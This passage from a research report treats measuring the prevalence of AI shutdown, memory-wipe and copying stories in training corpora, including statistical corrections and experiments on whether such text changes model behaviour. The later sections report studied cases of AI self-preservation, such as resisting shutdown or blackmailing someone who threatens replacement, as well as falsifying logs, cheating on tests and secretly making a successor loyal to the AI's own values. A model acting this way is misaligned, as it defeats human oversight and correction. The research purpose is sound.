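However, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that when pilot labels both guided the allocation and counted in the final estimate, nominal 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. Leaving the pilot out of the final estimate avoids this problem but wastes some labels. They also found that unequal allocation can make the estimate worse when a classifier gives confident scores to documents that people would label differently. Finding no cases in a small pilot of unflagged documents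 therefore doesn't mean that group needs no more labels.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

There is a shortcut that needs no new labels from the corpus if someone already knows the classifier's recall and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flagged share of a corpus is the sum of the true cases that the classifier catches and its false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

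Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.5 percent of a corpus and has 90 percent recall. The estimate then depends almost entirely on its specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.44% |
| 99.7% | 0.22% |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.11% |

If specificity were 99.5 percent, false alarms alone would account for every flagged document. At 99.4 percent, the expected number of false alarms would exceed the number of flagged documents, so the formula would give a negative estimate, which is impossible. Measuring a specificity of 99.7 percent to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 11,500 hand-labelled non-cases, and even then the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.33 percent.

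*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. A rapid test found HIV in 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. A standard range around the corrected figure would extend well below zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original method for calculating the range performs poorly.

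Borrowing error rates from another kind of text is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies language models that mark other models' answers. It summarises a judge's quality as J (recall plus specificity minus 1) and shows that the effect of mistakes in borrowed error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison there that used the same error rates for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence. Someone who measured a classifier's error rates on published science fiction and applied them to both fan fiction and film reviews could make the same mistake.

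When stories are rare, a small change in specificity can greatly change the estimate, even if J is high. The classifier in the table has a J of about 0.9, yet a change of 0.2 percentage points in specificity takes the estimate from 0.22 percent to zero. Low prevalence also means the method needs many human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and found that correcting the judge would take fewer human labels than checking random answers in only 6 of 56 pairings. By their formula, correcting the classifier in the invented corpus would take about 17 times as many human labels as checking a random sample to reach the same precision.

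Researchers can also estimate recall and specificity from the weighted two-phase sample and put them into the correction formula. This gives 0.13 percent again because it only rearranges the same numbers. The correction is most useful as a quick test of someone else's flagged share. If a plausible change in specificity reduces the estimate to zero, the flagged share is very weak evidence of prevalence.

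### When prediction-powered inference helps

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed another way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The machine labels everything, people label a random sample, and the differences between them in that sample correct the machine's average:

estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label)

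The first average covers the whole corpus and the second covers only the human-labelled sample. The machine's labels don't have to be accurate, because the second average removes their bias.

In the invented corpus, the machine's average is 2 percent. Suppose people label 11,000 random documents, of which the machine flagged 220, and find 14 true cases. The correction is (14 − 220) / 11,000, or −1.87 percentage points, so the estimate is again about 0.13 percent. But its standard error is about 130,000 documents, almost four times that of the human labels alone, because the number of false alarms in the sample varies by about 14 from one random draw to another and each sampled document represents about 9,100 in the corpus.

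*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a number λ. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and if λ is 1, it is the original method. The best λ for the invented corpus is about 0.06, so the estimate barely uses the classifier. The standard error falls to 33,400, only slightly below the 34,300 for human labels alone.

The figure of 33,400 also appears in the table of designs, for labels allocated in proportion to group size. The figures match because, in a large sample, a well-tuned λ gives essentially the same result as taking the average human label among flagged documents and among unflagged ones, then weighting each average by group size. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this weighted average is the best possible estimate with yes-or-no labels. They also prove that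 even the original method is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen when both use the same random sample. But their simulations covered prevalences from 10 to 90 percent, where all of these methods do much better than they would for shutdown stories.

*PPI++* describes its tuning as "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only with enough labels, because the method estimates λ from the same scarce human labels and errors in λ add noise. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between machine and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and about 0.01 for 11,000. In the invented corpus, the correlation is 0.23, so the method would probably help slightly with 11,000 labels but not with 20. The thresholds are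 only a guide here, because yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual error ranges can be too narrow when the same labels are used to set λ and produce the estimate.

For counting rare documents, the choice of which ones to label matters far more than the formula applied afterwards. The two-phase design in the worked example nearly halves the standard error with the same 11,000 labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues found something similar in more ordinary evaluations, where the best correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent after they had divided the items into ten groups by machine score.

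Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, using prediction-powered inference with separate samples from each group. They expect the largest gains when the machine's accuracy differs between groups. The method could suit a corpus where a classifier works well on Wikipedia plots and badly on role-play. It would help most if the classifier gave a detailed score within each group, since a plain yes or no is the same for every flagged document.

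### From documents to tokens

Estimating exposure requires the share of tokens that belong to shutdown stories, so labellers record the length of each story they find. The researcher then averages the story tokens per sampled document, counting documents without a story as zero, and multiplies by the number of documents in the group to estimate its total story tokens.

Suppose 57 of the 60 stories in the flagged sample average 400 tokens, and the other three are novellas of 30,000 tokens each. The sample then contains 112,800 story tokens, which scales up to about 226 million in the flagged group. The three novellas are 5 percent of the stories but contain 80 percent of the tokens. If the sample had included only one of them, the estimate would have been 106 million. The standard error of the token estimate is about 46 percent, compared with 13 percent for the estimated number of stories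 in the flagged group.

The estimate is even more sensitive to story length in the unflagged group. If that group's single story has 500 tokens, it adds about 5 million tokens to the total. If it were another 30,000-token novella, it would add 294 million and more than double the estimate.

One solution is to sample tokens instead of documents. The researcher picks random token positions in each group, and labellers read the surrounding text to decide whether each position falls inside a shutdown story. A document's chance of being sampled rises in proportion to its length, and the share of positions inside stories directly estimates the share of tokens in them. This prevents a single novella from distorting the result, but labellers have to read more to find where long stories begin and end.

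Prediction-powered inference could be more useful for measuring story length than for counting documents. A language model could estimate the length of the shutdown story in each flagged document, and people could check a sample. If the model's lengths correlated at 0.8 with the human ones, and there were enough human labels to tune the method well, the standard error for the flagged group would fall by about 40 percent.

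### Near-duplicates

An estimate of exposure should include every near-duplicate left in the corpus. To estimate the number of distinct texts instead, the researcher can search the corpus for near-copies of each sampled story and divide that story's weight by the number of copies found. Suppose 20 of the 60 flagged stories are film synopses with 40 near-copies each, all of them flagged, and the other 40 are unique. The synopses count as half a story in total, and the estimate falls from 120,000 documents to 81,000 distinct texts.

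Duplicates don't invalidate the error range if the researcher draws individual documents at random, but they can if the researcher draws whole files or websites, because one file might contain dozens of copies of the same synopsis. A thousand documents from ten files can give a much less precise estimate than a thousand from across the corpus. When sampling whole files or websites, the researcher should calculate the error range from the variation between them. The test sample should also exclude near-copies of the classifier's training examples, which would make the classifier's recall look too high.

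### An audit of another rare kind of text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a comparably rare category, text in African American Language (AAL), in 12 large open corpora. AAL is a group of English varieties spoken by many African Americans. They used a classifier built on Twitter posts to select every document for which AAL was the most likely label. They screened eight corpora in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of files from each of the four largest.

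| Corpus | Documents screened | Share flagged as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 0.03% |
| DCLM-baseline (sample) | 105 million | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 100, and the corpus with the strict educational filter has the lowest.

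Deas and colleagues report the highest share, 0.18 percent, for a sample of RedPajama-v2, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points. If the sample's 176 million documents had been drawn independently, the margin would have been below 0.001 points, so most of it probably reflects differences between files. The 0.18 percent figure is doubtful, though, because they list 684,099 flagged documents beside it, which would be 0.39 percent of the sample.

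Three native AAL speakers with backgrounds in linguistics or computational linguistics then judged 1,054 flagged texts from C4. They agreed well on whether a text contained features of AAL, with a kappa of 0.75.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share that annotators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
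| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Precision fell as the classifier's confidence rose. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A classifier for shutdown stories could similarly mislabel a shop page that lists dozens of robot films.

Weighting also matters in the audit because Deas and colleagues deliberately chose more texts with high scores. A simple average over the judged texts would give a precision of about 34 percent, while weighting each band by its size in C4 gives about 42 percent.

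Multiplying C4's 0.07 percent by this precision would still not give the prevalence of AAL. The five bands contain about 60,000 documents, while the classifier flagged 280,604 in C4, so the human judgements cover only about a fifth of the flagged documents. The annotators also judged no unflagged documents, so the audit can't show how much AAL the classifier missed. It could have missed a lot, because it was trained on tweets, and most web pages look very different from tweets.

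Document length also affects these shares. In a sample from RedPajama-v2, documents flagged as AAL were about 35 percent shorter on average than those flagged as White Mainstream English, so AAL's share of tokens may be smaller than its share of documents. Shutdown stories could make up a larger share of tokens than of documents if many of them come from long works of fan fiction.

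## Comparing hostile and benign framings

Researchers can also use a labelled sample to estimate the ratio of hostile to benign stories, but this is harder than estimating the total. A labeller who mistakes a benign story for a hostile one changes the ratio but not the total. A search that misses a larger share of benign stories than of hostile ones also distorts the ratio, even if researchers know exactly how many stories it misses overall.

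### Searches that favour hostile stories

Search lists built from words such as "kills" and "evil", like much of the Tice blocklist, find hostile stories more readily than benign ones. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 stories of each kind, and a search finds 90 percent of the hostile ones and 45 percent of the benign ones. It returns 900 hostile stories and 450 benign ones, so a true balance of 1:1 looks like 2:1. In general,

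observed ratio = true ratio × (recall for hostile stories / recall for benign stories)

To correct the ratio between the two framings, researchers have to divide each count by the recall for that framing. Here the overall recall is 67.5 percent, and dividing the 1,350 stories found by 0.675 gives the correct total of 2,000, but it scales up both framings equally and leaves the ratio at 2:1.

Those separate figures are hard to measure because labellers find so few stories in unflagged text. In the earlier invented corpus of 100 million documents, they found 60 stories in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. Suppose 40 of the 60 were hostile and 20 benign. The table shows how the ratio of hostile to benign stories depends on the unflagged stories.

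| Stories in the unflagged group | Hostile documents | Benign documents | Hostile to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 40,000 | 2.0:1 |
| 9,800, all hostile | 89,800 | 40,000 | 2.2:1 |
| 9,800, all benign | 80,000 | 49,800 | 1.6:1 |
| 55,000, all benign | 80,000 | 95,000 | 0.8:1 |

The last row uses the upper limit for the unflagged group. So a sample that narrows the total to between 0.10 and 0.18 percent of documents still doesn't show which framing is more common.

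*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models that check automated transaction agents for faults. When a checker finds only about a fifth of the faults, readers can't infer the true rate from a reported rate of zero, and any reported rate above zero is an undercount of unknown size. A researcher whose search finds almost no benign copying stories likewise can't infer from that result how common they are.

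Calculating the ratio of hostile to benign stories separately for each search method shows how much it depends on the search. For example, a keyword search for "robot" near "deactivated" might return three hostile stories for every benign one, while an embedding search based on a few peaceful shutdown scenes returns equal numbers. In that case, neither ratio is a good estimate for the corpus, and the researcher needs to label more of the text that the searches didn't flag.

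### Labellers who confuse the framings

Some benign stories are easy to mislabel because they mention a threat. Tice and colleagues generated documents about well-behaved AIs for their training experiment, and in many of them the AI considers a harmful action before rejecting it. A labeller who judges by vocabulary alone could label such a document hostile.

Suppose every story is either hostile or benign, and a labeller gives the hostile label to 95 percent of the hostile stories and 20 percent of the benign ones. If 65 percent of all the stories receive the hostile label, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true share:

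true hostile share = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60

The true ratio is therefore 1.5:1, while the raw labels suggest almost 1.9:1.

The formula works much better here than for a whole corpus, because neither framing is rare among the stories. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, likewise applies the formula only to reports that an initial screen had flagged, 78 percent of which were true cases.

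The result still depends on how often the labeller mistakes benign stories for hostile ones. The true hostile share would be 65 percent if that error rate were 10 percent instead of 20, and 54 percent if it were 30 percent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its error range. The study estimated a classifier's error rates from 164 hand-checked pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. It then recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time with a new random draw of papers and slightly different error rates, and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the range. If people had labelled 1,000 stories, and the error rates came from 100 hostile and 100 benign test stories, the range around 60 percent would be roughly 53 to 67 percent. Treating the error rates as exact would give 56 to 64 percent, which is too narrow.

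The test stories should also be a random subsample of the main sample, weighted in the same way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the correction goes wrong when labelling errors are related to the score used to pick the sample. This could easily happen with framings, because a story full of words such as "evil" is both easy to find and easy to label as hostile. A test set of high-scoring stories would therefore make the labeller look too accurate.

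Comparisons between sources need separate error rates for each source. Suppose half the stories are hostile in both fan fiction and film discussion, but the labeller calls 20 percent of benign stories hostile in fan fiction and 35 percent in film discussion. The raw hostile shares are 57.5 and 65 percent. Correcting both with the fan fiction error rates gives 50 and 60 percent, which widens the gap from 7.5 to 10 points when the true gap is zero. In Fiedler's simulations, shared error rates produced worse comparisons than no correction when a judge was much better at assessing one model than another. He recommends measuring J, his summary of a judge's quality, separately for each group. If the values clearly differ, the groups shouldn't share a correction.

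With more than two framings, researchers need to know how often labellers confuse each pair. The table gives invented error rates for three framings.

| True framing | Labelled hostile | Labelled tragic | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Tragic | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Benign | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If the true shares were 30 percent hostile, 50 percent tragic and 20 percent benign, the labels would show 38 percent hostile, 38 percent tragic and 24 percent benign. Tragic stories would seem no more common than hostile ones, although they outnumber them five to three. To recover the true shares, researchers solve one equation for each label. For the hostile label, it is

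0.38 = 0.90 × hostile + 0.20 × tragic + 0.05 × benign

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to label 2,977 British police incident logs as showing no evidence, uncertain evidence or strong evidence of several kinds of vulnerability. The model was oversensitive, so adjusting for its errors lowered the estimates for every kind. The error ranges remained wide, especially for the rarer kinds, partly because people had checked only a small sample. Estimates for rare framings would have the same problem.

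### Stories that are neither hostile nor benign

In many stories, the machine pleads for its life, its friends mourn it, or it sacrifices itself to save someone. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) discusses the death of Roy Batty, an artificial human in *Blade Runner* (1982). Batty saves the policeman who has been hunting him, then gives a lyrical speech as he dies. A page that describes only this scene could be benign or tragic, depending on whether it presents him as accepting his death. A full synopsis would be hostile, because Batty kills the head of the company that made him after learning that the man can't extend Batty's life.

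Self-sacrifice is easier to classify. In *The Iron Giant* (1999), a robot flies into a missile to save a town. Under the codebook this is benign, even though a boy mourns the robot, because it chooses its own destruction and nobody else gets hurt. Labellers who treat every sad ending as tragic would remove many such stories from the benign count. Researchers who care about grief can record it in a separate field.

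The table shows invented counts for 1,000 stories, each with one event.

| Event | Hostile | Benign | Tragic | Mixed | No framing or outcome shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 220 | 80 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 600 |
| Memory wipe | 20 | 40 | 120 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Copying | 60 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 220 | 330 | 80 | 70 | 1,000 |

The same counts support very different ratios.

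| Treatment of tragic and mixed stories | Hostile | Benign | Hostile to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both out | 300 | 220 | 1.4:1 |
| Count mixed stories on both sides, leave out tragic ones | 380 | 300 | 1.3:1 |
| Count tragic stories as benign, leave out mixed ones | 300 | 550 | 0.5:1 |
| Count tragic stories as hostile, leave out mixed ones | 630 | 220 | 2.9:1 |

Classifying tragic stories differently is enough to change the ratio by a factor of more than five. The right classification depends on what the researcher wants to know. In a study of violence or deceit, it would be misleading to count a robot that pleads but harms nobody as hostile. But the robot does want to stay on, so a study of self-preservation might reasonably group its story with the hostile ones.

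The overall ratio also hides differences between events. In the invented sample, hostile shutdown stories outnumber benign ones by almost three to one, while benign stories are more common for memory wipes and copying. A corpus with a larger share of copying stories would look more benign overall, even if writers portrayed each event the same way as in this sample.

Researchers should therefore publish the full table of events and framings for each source, with counts of documents, tokens and distinct stories, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they need. Each count also needs an error range, because some will be small. The count of 20 hostile memory-wipe stories in the example has a range of roughly 12 to 31, so researchers would need a larger sample before dividing those stories further by source.

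### Routine restarts, backups and copies

Operators restart real AI systems, back them up and run many copies at once, usually without incident, but such events would make dull stories. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, which uses science fiction to test AI decisions, note that writers need to make stories interesting enough for people to pay for them. This may draw attention away from the mundane problems that real robots face. A count limited to stories will therefore contain few uneventful cases, however common they are in practice.

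Some descriptions of AI shutdown and copying appear in factual text. A company might announce that it is retiring a chatbot, or a manual might explain how to run a model on several machines. Most of these pages don't count as stories under the codebook, because they describe no particular event or don't present the software as a mind.

Including factual pages about routine restarts, backups and copies of AI systems in the benign total could reverse the result. Suppose a corpus contains 300,000 hostile stories, 220,000 benign stories and 2 million such pages. Hostile stories outnumber benign ones by 1.4 to 1, but adding the factual pages to the benign total makes benign texts outnumber hostile ones by 7.4 to 1.

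It is reasonable to include these pages. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis applies to factual text, and a model might learn from thousands of calm notices that retiring a chatbot is unremarkable. Journalists are also more likely to describe the one test in which a model resisted shutdown than the hundred in which it complied, so counting only eventful reports would bias the comparison toward hostile framings.

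A manual that never mentions how the AI responds doesn't show the AI accepting shutdown or copying. It would be better to report routine factual pages like this in a separate row, limited to AI systems so that instructions for ordinary servers don't dominate it. A factual report of a model helping with its own shutdown still belongs with the benign stories.

### How fiction, film and news portray AI

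No one seems to have measured the balance between hostile and benign stories about AI shutdown, memory wipes or copying. The closest studies examine the broader question of whether the AI is a friend or an enemy, usually in films.

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* has the largest sample, with more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. The article used a model trained to identify films with AI characters and classify each character's relationship with humanity. AI was villainous about half the time, a share that has stayed steady for seventy years. AI characters appeared in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films from the current decade.

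This is close to the even balance that the AI Futures Project assumed, but it supports that assumption only weakly. The article gives no error rates for the model. If the model made mistakes at the rates in the earlier example, an observed 50 percent would mean that only 40 percent of the portrayals were actually villainous. A label for a whole film is also a poor guide to the events in it. The article cites *WALL-E* (2008) as a sympathetic portrayal of AI, but the film also contains a hostile shutdown, in which a spaceship's captain has to fight the autopilot to switch it off.

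Peiro and colleagues found 113 films by searching IMDb, a film database, for keywords about robots and artificial intelligence, and collected 565 pages of synopses. Software divided the text into six classes according to which words tended to occur together, and the researchers named the classes.

| Class | Share of classified text |
|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% |
| Support | 22.11% |
| Relationship | 16.81% |
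| Production | 13.95% |
| Rule | 11.78% |
| Institution | 8.28% |

The antagonist class is slightly larger than the support class, but it comes mainly from the *Terminator* films, while the support class comes mainly from *Star Wars*. The gap therefore partly reflects how many films each series has and how long their synopses are. Typical words in the support class include "fight", "battle" and "destroy", although its machines mostly help people. A search for violent words would pick up many of these friendly machines, and a careless labeller might call them hostile.

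Sermanet and colleagues report a much gloomier figure. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, then to describe the situation behind each important decision and suggest alternative actions. It listed 824 works, including 95 scientific books. In a test set, only 21.2 percent of the machines' decisions in the original works matched what human raters considered desirable. This figure doesn't represent all 824 works or science fiction in general, because the test set covers only six works, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, and the figure counts only answers on which all the raters agreed.

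Their larger set provides one of the few figures on self-preservation. The model tagged the reasons for problematic decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works, and self-preservation accounted for 5.1 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for misinterpreted directives. This suggests that machine self-preservation is only one of many causes of trouble in fiction. But the model tagged the works from memory and sometimes got the motive wrong. In its account of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks humanity to protect the planet's future, but in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. Such errors would make self-preservation look less common than it is.

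Close readings of films tend to find patterns that a split between hostile and benign AI would miss. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports that AI is evil in films about a threat to humanity, good in films about its own liberation, and more ambivalent in films about relationships with people. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, based on a study of more than 50 films, describes fear of AI as remarkably consistent over time. Neither gives a usable ratio of hostile to benign portrayals, because that ratio depends on which films the researcher includes.

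For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with six critics and a writer to choose 115 fictional AI systems, using criteria that included diversity in kinds of intelligence. Their statistical analysis sorted the systems into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure, but did not divide them into good and evil. Because the list was chosen partly for variety, it includes unusual cases that are useful for writing a codebook, but it can't show how common each type is.

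News coverage may be friendlier than film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of public opinion in eight countries, cites an analysis of the *New York Times* that found coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. It also cites work that didn't support the idea that AI news is mainly negative. These studies predate ChatGPT, so they don't include coverage of recent chatbots. Optimism about other AI topics, such as medical software, also may not extend to stories about an AI being switched off.

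Even a perfect study of famous films wouldn't give the ratio of hostile to benign framings in web text, because each film counts once in the study but may appear on thousands of pages. Suppose the study covers ten hostile films and ten benign ones, and each hostile film has five times as many pages about it as each benign one. If every page repeated its film's framing, about 83 percent of the pages would be hostile. The study would also leave out most fan fiction and role-play, where amateur writers may portray machines differently.

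Pages about a film don't always repeat its framing. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* found 121 mentions of 18 famous film robots in 102 computing publications from 1973 to 2017. A technical paper that names a murderous robot only as an example of a walking machine contains no hostile story. Researchers can use a list of famous works to choose search terms and test a codebook, but they have to measure the ratio of hostile to benign framings on passages sampled from the corpus.

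## Whether the amount of such text changes model behaviour

Researchers have to train models on different text and compare the results to find out whether the stories change a model's behaviour, because counts alone can't show this. Tice and colleagues, who built the blocklist, ran the first such controlled experiment. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted their paper in 2026. The figures here come from the revised paper, which differs in places from a summary they posted in December 2025.

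### The Tice experiment

The main comparison involved four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and only the text about AI differed. One model received ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced every document that the blocklist flagged with random documents from the rest of the corpus. The other two received ordinary text mixed with about 1 percent synthetic documents, which were about AIs that choose harmful actions for one model and AIs that choose the safe alternative for the other.

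Language models wrote the synthetic documents in many forms, including research papers, news articles, film summaries and science-fiction passages. The researchers then tested each model on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one example, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents from them. They asked the models every question in eight versions, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

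| Training text | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised the score by six points on questions that resembled them and by almost nothing on the others.

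The 45 and 51 percent scores are both close to the 50 percent that random answers would give. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. Because every question appears in both orders, this bias moves a score towards 50 percent. A model that picked by position on half the questions and chose the misaligned action on 31 percent of the rest would score about 41 percent. Part of the fall from 45 to 31 percent could therefore come from a weaker position bias in the filtered model. A score of 9 percent is much harder to explain this way.

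The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their error ranges of one or two percentage points cover how much the scores change with the wording of the question, but not how much they would change after repeating the training with a different random starting point. A difference of six points could therefore be partly luck, while one of 36 points almost certainly isn't.

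### Timing and later training

Developers turn a trained model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training. They also trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These late versions were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the number used for models trained on them throughout. The table shows how often the models chose misaligned answers to the article questions.

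| Synthetic documents | When the model saw them | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, AI discourse filtered out | | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned | Final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
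| Aligned | Final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before post-training, adding a small amount of text late in training changed behaviour more than adding ten times that amount throughout training. A score of 73.5 percent is also well above chance, so misaligned documents can make a model more likely to give misaligned answers.

After post-training, the model that had seen the most misaligned text chose misaligned actions less often than the model that had seen none of these documents. The two models that saw a tenth as much of it near the end chose them more often. The researchers have no clear explanation for why the same kind of text was followed by better or worse behaviour depending on when the model saw it. The misalignment rate of the model that saw the most misaligned text also fell early in midtraining, even though it was still receiving misaligned documents at the same rate.

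After post-training, the gap between the filtered and ordinary models shrank from 14 percentage points to four. The benefit of the aligned documents shrank too but remained substantial. The researchers also gave the same test to OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size that wasn't trained on these synthetic documents. It scored 15.2 percent, as low as their model that had aligned documents added late in training. Their post-training followed OLMo-3's but left out its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Other differences in training can evidently matter as much as adding hundreds of millions of tokens about good AIs.

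Documents can also change what a model learns from its later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme took pretrained models and trained them on documents about a written specification of how a model should behave, before giving them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Counting stories in the pretraining corpus would not measure this kind of interaction.

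The December 2025 summary and the revised paper disagree about the effect of further training the finished assistant on harmless tasks. In the summary, Tice and colleagues reported that about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code undid much of the post-training. Models that had seen ordinary or misaligned text went back to their earlier rates of misaligned answers. In the revised experiment, which used 728 million tokens, all the models stayed close to where post-training had left them. The revised result is the one to use, and it removes one reason to worry that hostile stories leave a hidden tendency that resurfaces later.

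The aligned documents gave no protection against training on harmful examples. When the researchers trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, every model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

Adding aligned documents also seemed to reduce general ability slightly. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. Accuracy on an easy science test dropped from 85 to 74 percent when the documents were present throughout training. When the model was trained on a filtered corpus with the same kind of documents, the science score barely changed, but a mathematics score fell from 35 to 24 percent. This inconsistency suggests some of the losses are chance differences between single training runs.

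### Stories worked less well than direct descriptions

The synthetic documents in the main experiment were mostly short, dense accounts of what an AI does in a difficult situation. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction, which are closer to the stories this report covers. One contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. The researchers added each collection to a filtered corpus during midtraining, where it made up 1 to 2 percent of the text.

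Neither collection performed nearly as well as the direct descriptions. The stories about the invented being improved results compared with ordinary text, but only when the prompt told the model that it was that being. The researchers suggest that most of the text in long fiction is about plot, scenery and other characters. The rewritten works average about 169,000 tokens, so an AI companion could appear on many pages without facing a serious choice. The length of a novel may have little to do with the effect of a shutdown story within it, which is a good reason to record the span of each story.

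However, the comparison favours the direct descriptions because the researchers built them from scenarios like those in the article questions. It shows that general stories about good AIs transferred poorly to this test in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Such stories might transfer better to a different test or in a larger model.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, describes three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, one on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and one on neither set. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three versions were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, with no safety training that might hide the documents'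 effects.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first experiment. In seven tests of chat behaviour, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored similarly. The misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the aligned version did better on a test in which the model could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither set of documents on all seven tests.

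OpenAI also tested the three versions of the model on multi-step tasks, including some where they could falsify logs or cheat on impossible programming problems. On average, the versions didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore replicates the original finding on tests that closely resemble the training documents, but not on tests that resemble them less.

The blackmail result is especially hard to reconcile with a simple version of the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. If models mainly copy the behaviour they read about, documents about harmful AIs should have made blackmail more common, but the model trained on them blackmailed less often than the one that saw no such documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment in either form makes the issue more prominent, which may help the model learn good behaviour from later training. The documents may also have taught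 the model to recognise a test. The experiment didn't control for this, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model would behave better in real use.

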